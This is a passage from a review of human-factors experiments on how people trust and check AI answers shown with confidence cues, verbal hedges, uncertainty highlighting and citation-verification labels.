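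That last result depended on quick feedback, which readers rarely get. A pilot who has treated the wrong kind of ice can feel the aircraft getting worse within moments, while someone who accepts an unsupported citation may find out months later or never. The display also showed the aid's confidence in its own diagnosis, so it was closer to a confidence cue than to a second system's verdict.

Other experiments suggest that people waste much of the information in a graded signal. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave yes-or-no judgements, each with an estimate of its certainty. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. People using it performed close to the worst of the researchers' mathematical models for combining two opinions, and much less efficiently than two people working together. The main problem was that participants relied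 too little on the aid's advice.

Zhang and colleagues found a related difficulty when people had to keep track of several levels of reliability at once. Participants sorted shapes into two categories with advice from cartoon figures that differed in reliability. In the first experiment, each figure appeared in a separate session. In the second, the researchers mixed the figures at random. A figure's reliability then had less effect on performance, and whether its advice was right on that trial mattered more. A page of citations with green, amber and red badges also mixes reliability levels. The colours have familiar meanings, unlike the cartoon figures, but a reader still has to learn how often each colour is wrong.

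### When reliability changes

A verifier's error rate can shift when a developer updates the model behind it, changes the threshold for a tick or uses the verifier on a new subject. Recent experiments give little reason to expect readers' trust to shift accordingly. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more blue squares or more orange ones. The task was hard because the split was always 51 to 49. After participants gave a first answer, an automated aid gave its own, and they could then change theirs. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest.

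Participants rated their trust in the aid after every ten images. The ratings did not change measurably in either group or differ between the groups. But Holland and colleagues report that participants with the improving aid became more willing to switch to its answer, while those with the worsening aid became less willing. These changes were small compared with the 50-percentage-point change in the aid's accuracy. By the paper's estimates, switching rose by roughly 10 percentage points in the first group and fell by roughly 15 in the second. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant by itself.

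The steady trust ratings are less surprising given that nobody told participants which answers were right, and the images were so close to an even split that they could hardly have known when the aid was wrong. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, therefore repeated the design with another 80 people and showed them the correct answer every time. Trust still did not follow the aid's accuracy. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had become no better than chance.

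Holland and Neyedli read this as complacency, partly because participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's. That is weak evidence, because a person who follows an aid at a constant rate will get more answers right when the aid improves and fewer when it deteriorates, even without noticing either change. The lasting effect of the first impression is stronger evidence, since participants who started with the perfect aid later saw it give about 75 wrong answers.

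The findings are mixed. In an earlier, similar experiment described by Holland and colleagues, trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving. Zhang and colleagues cite a simulated X-ray task in which people revised their estimates of an aid's reliability as it changed. They also cite an experiment in which people who adjusted their estimates well were no better at spotting the aid's failures. All of these findings come from sessions of a few hundred quick decisions. Someone who reads ten cited answers a week would take months to see that many, and would seldom learn which badges had been wrong.

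### When is it reasonable to stop looking?

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have looked more often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected around 2000 that most experiments never established this. Even a rational person monitoring a machine will sometimes look away to do other work, and miss whatever goes wrong then, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked, given how often the aid fails, how serious a failure would be and what else needs doing. The researcher then has to show that the person looked less often than that. Merritt and colleagues accept the general point, and add that favouring one's own tasks over the automated one may be rational when the aid is very reliable.

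Alberdi and colleagues (2009) raise a related complaint about the term "over-reliance". People miss what an alerting system misses for several reasons, and using a term that implies a faulty attitude encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

The objection partly holds for the founding experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants that the gauges were now automated and that they should concentrate on steering and fuel, so participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. If the aim was to do well at the whole session, and a missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds, occasional neglect may have been sensible.

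Some of the results count against this defence. The people with the alternating aid caught many more faults than those with the constant aid, yet they steered and managed fuel no worse. The people with the constant aid therefore gained nothing measurable by looking less, although a modest gain could have gone unnoticed in an experiment this small. The students in Skitka's experiment also steered no better with an aid, so any attention it saved them did not improve their steering. It is even harder to defend following a wrong instruction as an efficient use of time when a reliable gauge on the same screen contradicted it.

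Outside the laboratory, people often adjust how closely they watch. Balfe and colleagues observed British railway signallers working with software that sets routes for trains. The signallers rarely switched it off, but they watched it more closely when they expected to step in, and sometimes set a route themselves before the software could set a different one. Of the aspects of trust the researchers asked about, signallers' understanding of the software stood out more than its reliability, which was high everywhere. These were experienced staff who knew what kinds of mistakes the software made, whereas few readers know what kinds a verifier makes.

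Glancing at a gauge takes a second, but finding the relevant passage in a cited report may take ten minutes, so readers can reasonably check citations much less often than operators check gauges. A reader who leaves most ticked links unopened may be behaving sensibly if few ticks are false and little depends on the claim.

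## How do readers respond when an AI answer displays its own confidence?

Like reliability badges, confidence cues are machine-generated signals about which answers to trust more. Several large experiments have tested how people react to these cues in AI answers.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people made decisions with advice from an AI model. Those who saw the model's confidence in each prediction were more willing to follow it when confidence was above 80% and less willing when it was below 60%. Their trust was therefore more appropriate, but their decisions were no more accurate.

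Displaying confidence can calibrate people's trust without making their answers more accurate if they and the model find the same cases hard, which is how the researchers explained their result. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 72 right out of the 80 it is highly confident about, and 11 right out of the 20 it is unsure about. Someone who always follows the model scores 83. Someone who follows it only when it is confident, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, also scores 83 if they get 11 of those 20 right. Their trust is well calibrated, but their own judgement is no more accurate than the model's on the questions it is unsure about. A reader who could look up those 20 answers and get 17 right would score 89. Citations let readers do this, at least when the linked page contains the answer.

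### Hedges in words

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Their 404 participants, all in the United States, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of these answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no sign that an answer was wrong.

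| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI and how accurate their answers were. These hedges restored most of the accuracy people lost by seeing the AI's answers, though that loss was large partly because the system was wrong half the time.

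Random hedges made people more accurate, probably because the hedges prompted some of them to look elsewhere. A search can expose a wrong answer even if the hedge that prompted it was random. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Recorded clicks on the AI's own links did not change measurably. One participant admitted judging by link titles alone and assuming the AI was right if a title agreed with it.

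A further, unplanned analysis complicates the conclusion that first-person hedges work better. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who never saw a hedge answered correctly 33.0% of the time. People in the first-person group did so 52.0% of the time when the AI's answer was hedged and 43.6% when it was not. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some questions had apparently made them warier of the system in general. In the impersonal group, the figures were 48.0% with a hedge and 32.8% without, so the benefit seems to have been confined to the hedged answers. These comparisons are rough because the estimates come from separate statistical models.

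When the AI was right, the impersonal hedge also reduced correct answers more, from 94.8% to 83.1%, while the first-person hedge reduced them from 92.2% to 89.2%. Readers who saw the impersonal hedge seem close to simply accepting fewer of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

The first-person hedge also made participants less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for answers without hedges. The impersonal hedge did not have this effect, so a company that wants people to keep using its product has some reason to prefer it, even though it did less to reduce errors.

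### The same words in other languages

How much a hedge affects readers' reliance on an answer also depends on how common hedges are in the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual speakers difficult geography questions along with the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...". Each participant chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up, both in English and in French, German or Japanese. There were 45 participants for each language pair.

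When an answer's opening words expressed strong certainty, participants relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is routine in Japanese, so a phrase like "I think" probably conveys less doubt than it does in English. An English warning translated word for word into Japanese may therefore be weaker than the original.

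Researchers prompted GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to include an expression of confidence in every exam answer. Among the answers it gave with strong certainty, 11% of those in English were wrong, as were roughly 15% to 18% of those in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Newer models will have different error rates, but the way people interpret hedges has probably changed less.

Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely even more on a plain statement than on one that begins with an expression of strong certainty, so an answer without a cue is not a neutral baseline. Someone who writes "the capital is Tarawa" sounds surer than someone who writes "I'm certain the capital is Tarawa", perhaps because there is little reason to mention certainty unless somebody might doubt the claim.

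### What do people think "confidence" means?

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of how the public reads confidence cues, and combines interviews, a survey and an experiment. In the interviews, eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. The designs included a label reading high or low confidence, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, a tick or warning symbol that opened to show more detail, and wording such as "reliable sources agree".

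All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these interpretations during a single interview.

If an answer labeled "85% confident" makes ten claims, a reader who thinks the figure is the chance that the whole answer is right may accept all ten or none. A reader who thinks it is the share of accurate claims should expect one or two errors and look for them.

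One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the checking was already done: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another, looking at the same designs, used confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself". The cue would replace the first person's checking but only redirect the second's. Interviews with eight young people cannot show how common either view is, but they do show that people can take a confidence cue to mean that an answer was verified when it wasn't, which would blur the difference between a confidence cue and a pass badge.

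In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw hedges explained them in different ways. Of 186 participants, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Only five took the hedge as encouragement to check the answer. A few suspected that the system was trying to avoid liability or seem human, and readers who suspect this have little reason to treat a hedged answer differently from any other.

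First-person hedges led more people to blame the uncertainty on the system's own limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% for impersonal hedges), while impersonal hedges led more people to blame poor information or a hard question. This may partly explain why "I'm not sure" made readers warier of the system's other answers. A limitation of the system, unlike a hard question, could affect those answers too.

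Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Almost 95% said they checked AI answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The true rate of checking is probably lower, as with other self-reports of checking. The most common methods were searching online and reviewing the AI's sources. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common.

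The same people nonetheless said they would value a warning when the AI was unsure. Seventy-nine per cent thought this important for health advice, 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday information such as recipes. They seldom ask for one, perhaps because many have not thought of asking or doubt that a chatbot can judge its own answers.

### High and low confidence on the same answers

The experiment had 5,151 participants, again American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation and had to spend at least 30 seconds on it. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block pushed with a given force, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the designs contained a wrong answer, such as watering the plant every day or starting the drug at five times the correct dose.

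There were five kinds of indicator, as well as a version with none:

- a small label under the answer, reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources, with no expression of confidence
- source icons together with confident or doubtful wording in the answer

The researchers varied confidence separately from correctness, so a wrong answer was as likely to display high confidence as a right one. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

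Across the four indicators that expressed confidence, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. This difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but it matches the difference between right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62) in the same analysis. The displayed confidence affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though it carried no information about whether an answer was right. Its effect was not measurably different for right and wrong answers, so it did not help people tell them apart.

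The participants' reaction is understandable, since they had no way of knowing that the cue was meaningless, and outside an experiment a low score is usually some reason for doubt. It is more worrying that they rated the wrong answers, including one with a multiplied drug dose, so highly with or without a cue.

The type of indicator mattered even less. Trust was slightly higher with the small confidence label or the source icons than with a percentage, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. In many comparisons, the indicators did no better or worse than showing nothing.

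Once participants knew whether the chatbot's answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust or their overall impression of the chatbot, but correctness had a very large effect. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Participants did not rate accuracy again because they now knew the answer. Readers who never learn whether an answer is right may keep their first impression of it.

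Trust fell furthest after confident errors. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 points when the chatbot showed high confidence and by 0.41 when it showed low confidence, and this gap depended on whether the answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks an expectation that the confidence cue created. Part of the result could have a simpler explanation, which is that high confidence had raised people's opinion of the chatbot at the start, so trust had further to fall. They do not establish that confident errors left trust lower in the end than low-confidence errors did.

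The effect was also much milder than the interviews had suggested. One interviewee expected to be "very mad" at a confident mistake and to give up using AI. In the experiment, trust fell mostly because the answer was wrong, and the displayed confidence added comparatively little to the drop.

Medical answers received lower ratings than gardening ones, regardless of the confidence indicator. The researchers think that confidence cues may matter less when the stakes are high, but they found no reliable difference between topics in how much the cue shifted accuracy ratings. The medical answers also included advice to consult a health professional, which may itself have lowered the ratings.

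Participants in the experiment did not have to act on the answers and could not open the sources, so the results show how cues affect first impressions but not whether cues change what people check.

### One score, a score for each step, or shading on each word

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) directly recorded whether people checked AI responses. The 192 participants, nearly all graduates, answered eight hard medical questions with help from AI responses, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in a response or use a search panel on the same page. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and a second saw a bar showing a single uncertainty score for the whole response.

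A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning, which linked a central main claim to the arguments for and against it and gave each a score. A fourth group saw red shading on the words in the response that the model had been less likely to generate. They could point at a word to see its exact figure, and could hide shading below a chosen level.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
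|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| For the whole response | 65.7% | no clear change | no clear change | 61.7% |
| For each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| For each word | 73.0% | no clear change | no clear change | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The increase was not measurably different when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so there is no sign that people used the shading to pick out the correct answers. The diagram left agreement about the same but cut the share of responses in which people opened a link by more than two-fifths. None of the displays improved accuracy, and the small differences in accuracy could be chance.

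Marking doubtful words made people more accepting, and Villavicencio and colleagues think this is because the shading reassured readers about the text around it. If three words in a paragraph are red, the rest looks sound. The shading also measures how uncertain the model was about its wording, while readers want to know whether the facts are right. A model may give "usually" and "typically" similar probabilities, so the word turns red even though the choice doesn't affect the facts. It may also give a wrong dose a high probability, which leaves a dangerous error unshaded. Some participants found the shading useful for directing their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

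The diagram seems to have replaced some of readers' own checking. People who saw it checked less outside the system, and more of them reported basing their answers on the AI. Twelve participants in that group explained why they had not verified responses, compared with five who saw a single score and four who saw shaded words. One felt that the tool had already summarised everything important. People who saw the diagram did check more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while the group with no uncertainty display showed no clear difference. Some of the remaining checking was therefore aimed at answers that needed it, but it was not enough to raise accuracy.

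The diagram also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5, and the single score lowered it to 4.09. Participants who saw the diagram thus checked less while feeling less sure of the result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop checking because they feel satisfied. They may have found the diagram tiring, or felt that a question with so many arguments on both sides was too difficult for them.

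The experiment cannot isolate the effect of finer detail because the three displays also differed in appearance, in how the model produced the scores, and in how much they added to the response. The diagram was partly an explanation, and in the experiment with Theta, explanations made people more accepting of both right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the differences as realistic, since each level of detail normally comes with its own method and design. The results are therefore more useful for choosing between these three displays than for drawing general conclusions about detail. The researchers also tested many outcomes, so an effect as modest as the rise in agreement needs to be replicated.

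People checked the AI's answers far more in this experiment than in most others, so the confidence displays had more checking to reduce. The questions were medical, the search panel was in plain view, and many participants said they already knew that AI makes things up.

Highlighting parts of an answer to show how reliable they are has had mixed effects. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. They also cite an experiment by Hyo Jin Do and colleagues in which highlighting text according to how factual it was made answers easier to check and raised trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting lowered trust.

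### Why do the studies disagree?

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Kim and colleagues added only expressions of doubt to answers that otherwise looked sure, so trust was always more likely to fall than to rise. Warren and colleagues compared high confidence with low, so high confidence would be expected to earn more trust. When they averaged the two and compared them with no cue, they found little difference in trust. A reported finding that "confidence cues raise trust" may therefore mean either that people trusted answers with high scores more than those with low scores, or that they trusted answers with scores more than those without.

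Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, built a tool that recommended working hours to gig drivers and estimated what they would earn. Among the 51 drivers who used it over time, showing a range of possible earnings raised trust. The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to the tool's errors. Cautious wording, which presented the estimate as an average based on past data, made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low.

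A range suits this task because earnings vary from week to week. If the tool tells a driver to expect $600, it will often be wrong, but a range of $450 to $750 will usually be right. Medical facts don't vary like this, so "I'm not sure" about a drug dose means that the answer could be false, which gives readers good reason to trust it less.

The results also depend on what researchers measure. The displays tested by Villavicencio and colleagues did not clearly change how confident people were in the AI's answers, but one changed how often people agreed with the answers and another changed how often they checked them. In the hedging experiment, people became less willing to use the system again, though their beliefs about its competence and honesty barely changed. Either study could have missed its main result if it had relied on a single question about trust.

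The most important difference is whether the confidence cue matched the answer's correctness. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's suggestion marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. Half the suggestions were right. In eight puzzles the confidence matched correctness, with high confidence for right suggestions and low confidence for wrong ones. In seven it was reversed, and in the other five it was medium.

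The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence matched its correctness and by 2 points when the confidence was reversed. The gap shows that people followed the confidence cue and how much the benefit of the advice depended on it. The matching cue predictably worked better, since anyone who follows confident advice and ignores hesitant advice will do well in the first case and badly in the second. However, everyone saw the same puzzles with the same cues in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Every suggestion also came with a confidence level, so the study can't show whether displaying confidence is better than leaving it out.

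Showing low confidence was particularly harmful when the advice was correct. Participants who started with a wrong answer and then received a correct suggestion with low confidence kept their mistake more often than they fixed it. When the suggestion showed high confidence, the reverse was true. Wrong suggestions shown with high confidence also misled people, but most participants who had solved a puzzle correctly kept their answer.

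These figures are evidence against a recommendation in Warren and colleagues' paper that chatbots should lean towards cautious displays because confident errors damage trust more. Excessive caution also does harm, because it leads people to reject correct answers. Which mistake is worse depends on the task. Someone who doubts a correct drug dose can ask a pharmacist, but someone who has run out of ideas on a logic puzzle and doubts a correct suggestion loses the only good one available.

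Pilots avoided more stalls when they could see an ice detector's confidence, which changed with real conditions. But a cue that tracks correctness is not enough to make people more accurate if they have no better answer of their own, as in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment. Kim and colleagues' participants saw only a random cue, but they could search the internet, and they became more accurate.

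## Do verifier labels lead readers to check the right citations?

A label on a citation could lead readers to check more citations, to check the bad ones in particular, or to make better decisions about which claims to accept. More checking does not guarantee the other two, because someone who opens twice as many links may open only sound ones, or may open a bad one and miss the problem.

The experiment closest to testing a real verifier's labels recorded what people looked at but not whether they caught errors. The clearest evidence that labels improve decisions comes from an experiment that used colours to show a model's confidence in its own words, without comparing those words with a source.

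### Coloured underlines on quotations

The closest test is in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 26 creative professionals to develop climate stories with an AI assistant that drew on 162 research documents. The assistant's answers contained quotations with numbered links to their sources. Each participant spent 20 minutes with a plain version and 20 with one that underlined the quotations in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely the words matched the source. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the document at that passage.

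The verifier was a simple text-matching program. It labeled a quotation green if the words appeared exactly or almost exactly in the document, but it did not check whether the quotation supported the assistant's point.

According to the paper's abstract, the colours led people to hover over citations more and view more sources. Hovers rose from 3.46 to 21.35 per person, but 525 of the 555 hovers in the coloured version were on the underlined quotations, which were plain, non-interactive text in the other version. Hovers on the numbered links, which both versions had, fell from about 90 in total to 30. Some hovers on the quotations may also have been accidental, as the mouse crossed a long stretch of text.

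Opening a source is better evidence of checking. Participants opened sources 2.58 times on average with the colours and 1.77 times without them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The only statistically significant increase was in visits shorter than 30 seconds, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. That result is also doubtful, because the short and long visits reported for the version without colours add up to only about half of its total, which suggests that some durations are missing.

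There is stronger evidence that the colours directed attention. Among the 18 participants who hovered over both kinds of underline, low-confidence quotations received an average of 3.24 hovers each, compared with 0.86 for high-confidence ones. Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 low-confidence quotations, which the verifier had marked yellow or red, and found that 79 were wrong. The assistant had invented 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased the other 6.

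But the researchers did not measure whether participants caught more errors. Someone who hovered over a red quotation might have opened the source and then dropped the quotation, dropped it without checking the source, or used it anyway. The label would have redirected the person's checking in the first case and replaced it in the second, but the hover counts would be the same. The researchers also did not review the green quotations, so we don't know how many were wrongly marked green.

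Trust in the assistant rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. The increase may have been warranted if participants used the colours to avoid bad quotations. Participants may also have been reassured by seeing mostly green, since about 94% of all the quotations matched their sources well. The direct links to the quoted passages could have raised trust too, and the study cannot separate their effect from that of the colours.

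### Highlights that prompted a second look

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) measured both checking and decisions. In the study, 120 people in the United States chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length, and participants looked up the measurements with an AI search tool.

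One group saw green highlights on numbers to which the model had assigned a probability above 50% when generating them, and red highlights on the rest. A second group saw only the red highlights, and a third saw no highlights. The colours reflected the model's confidence; the tool did not compare the numbers with any source. The model did well on the first two pairs of cars. On the third, it often understated a large car's cargo space by reporting the figure with the rear seats up, and the highlighted versions tended to show that figure in red.

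On the third pair, 26% of participants without highlights chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The highlights helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among participants whose first query asked for the full comparison, 2 of 19 without highlights asked a useful follow-up question after a right answer and 2 of 19 after a wrong one. With highlights, 5 of 24 did so after a right answer and 15 of 31 after a wrong one. Most of the extra checking went to wrong answers, as the redirection hypothesis predicts.

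The experiment made checking unusually easy and effective. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so anyone who asked again got correct information. A real chatbot may repeat its error when asked again. Checking a cited report is also harder, as the experiment with Theta showed. Even in these favourable conditions, more than four in ten of those who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

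Adding green highlights to red ones made little difference, which suggests that the red warnings accounted for most of the improvement. But about 40 people per group may have been too few to detect a moderate effect from adding green. Participants rated the tool's reliability about the same with highlights (3.8 to 4.0 out of 5) as without them (4.1), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown that correct decisions doubled.

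*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) also tested a confidence cue, but added citations. This pilot experiment had only six participants, who each judged 40 quiz answers. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure", and half cited a source irrelevant to the question. Participants viewed the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After viewing it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an irrelevant one.

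The hedge more than doubled checking, but it could not direct participants to the bad citations because it was equally likely to appear with good ones. Half of the answers were correct, apparently whether or not the source matched, so participants who rejected answers because their sources were irrelevant must have rejected many correct ones.

In Sohn and colleagues' study, the hedge also lowered acceptance by 10 percentage points for irrelevant citations and by about 7 for matching ones. They report that it lowered acceptance mainly when the citation was irrelevant, but with 60 answers in each condition, the difference between the two drops is only two answers. The published figures also imply that participants accepted nearly all the unchecked answers with irrelevant sources but only about 62% of those with matching sources, though they should not have been able to tell the two apart without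 looking. Because the study had only six participants and this difference is unexplained, its results are weak evidence.

### What people say about the labels

Other studies asked people to rate labels without recording what they checked. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an AI answer about Beyoncé's films. About half the answer was wrong, and the Wikipedia paragraph that contradicted it was on the same page.

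Participants rated the plain answer first, then six versions labelled with scores for how well each word or phrase agreed with the paragraph. Two versions coloured the whole answer on a scale from red to green, two highlighted only the low-scoring parts, and two printed the scores as numbers. A verifier would normally produce such labels, but the researchers wrote the scores by hand and assumed they were reliable.

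All six versions raised trust in the AI system, from 2.63 out of 7 to between 3.21 and 3.62. The answer was as wrong as before, so the increase looks like miscalibration. But participants may have been rating the answer and labels together, and a system that marks its errors is more useful than one that doesn't.

The 17 people who had first rated the answer as fairly accurate lowered their trust after seeing the labels, while the other 87 raised theirs. Do and colleagues interpret this as calibration. Some of this change would probably have happened without the labels, because people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more typical one the next time.

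Participants found it easier to judge the answer's accuracy with three of the four coloured designs, but not with the numbers. Another design linked the answer to the paragraph with reference numbers, and one more highlighted the relevant parts of the paragraph. Both raised trust, but participants said they made the answer harder to check, with ratings of 3.81 out of 7 compared with 4.29 for the plain version.

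Scores from a real system may separate right answers from wrong ones much less clearly. *HoT* (2025) used a language model to rate highlighted facts in AI answers, partly on whether each one matched the information it referred to. The model gave its highest confidence level to 79.2% of the highlights in correct answers and 73.0% of those in incorrect ones.

Stated intentions are even weaker evidence. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that older Chinese adults said they were more inclined to verify chatbot answers when screenshots showed a set of safety cues, including source labels. The researchers did not observe any checking.

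### Checks that readers ask for

A system can also wait for the reader to request a check. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) tested this with 477 people, who each asked a supposed AI health assistant one question and received false information. In one example, the assistant claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

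One group of participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. A third had to press the button before continuing, and a fourth had neither.

The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice pressed it. The icon was a general caution, like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, so this result is not evidence against warning flags on particular claims.

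People who chose to press the button may already have been suspicious, although that cannot explain a fall in trust among those who had to press it. More seriously, every answer was false, so someone who became suspicious of everything would have done as well as someone who could tell good answers from bad. Participants also saw only one answer, with an unfamiliar button beside it, and might press the button less often after seeing fifty sound answers.

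Unlike an automatic tick, a check that runs only on request cannot reassure readers before they have decided to check, but it does nothing for the half who never ask for one.

### Passages or a verdict

A verifier has to find the relevant passage in a source before it can judge a claim, so it could show readers that passage with or instead of its verdict. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared showing people passages with showing them an AI's judgement, in an experiment with 162 people in the United States. Participants reviewed 15 details, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong.

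Only the first of the three groups could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The third saw a short explanation from a language model and had read in the instructions that "a different AI will check the answer".

| What participants could consult | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | All judgements correct |
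|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | about 91% | about 74% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | about 84% | about 81% | 83.1% |
| AI check | 25.4 seconds | about 98% | about 41% | 80.8% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy showed no statistically significant difference between groups, but the groups differed greatly in the errors they caught. People with the AI check accepted almost every right answer and missed more than half of the wrong ones.

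Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. Suppose 95% of the answers had been right and participants had behaved the same way. The group with the AI check would still have missed most of the errors, yet it would have judged about 95% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for the group with the full article.

For the AI check, Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify each answer. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, but it often argued for the error, so many of its verdicts were in effect false passes. A verifier designed to find errors would have helped participants catch more of them. The result shows how readily people accept a poor check when they cannot open the source. It does not show how they would treat a good check with a link to the source beside it.

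Participants rated their trust in the AI's explanations at 5.7 out of 7, the same rating the other group gave the article. The check also raised their trust in the system that extracted the answers, to 5.4, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article. A label could likewise make people trust a chatbot more even if the chatbot hasn't improved.

The harm occurred mostly in answers that were lists or summaries. The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts such as a location. Passages also had a weakness with the longer answers, which people who saw passages rejected more often than people with the full article did. Three paragraphs chosen for their shared words may omit some of what is needed to confirm a summary, and participants seem to have rejected answers because of that gap.

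Irons and colleagues explain the difference between passages and the AI check with an older idea from automation research, that automating the search for information is safer than automating the decision. Someone who reads three paragraphs still has to judge whether they support the answer, while someone who reads a verdict can skip that step. The time saved, about eight seconds per answer, may partly be time they would have spent judging.

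Explanations that argue both sides might keep readers involved in the decision. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which five groups of 25 people saw AI answers to science and mathematics problems that they were unlikely to be able to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: an argument for each answer, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning, or a summary of that reasoning. None of the groups saw a source or a verifier's label.

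| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | about 54% |
| An argument for it | 75% | about 57% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | about 47% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | about 53% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | about 52% |

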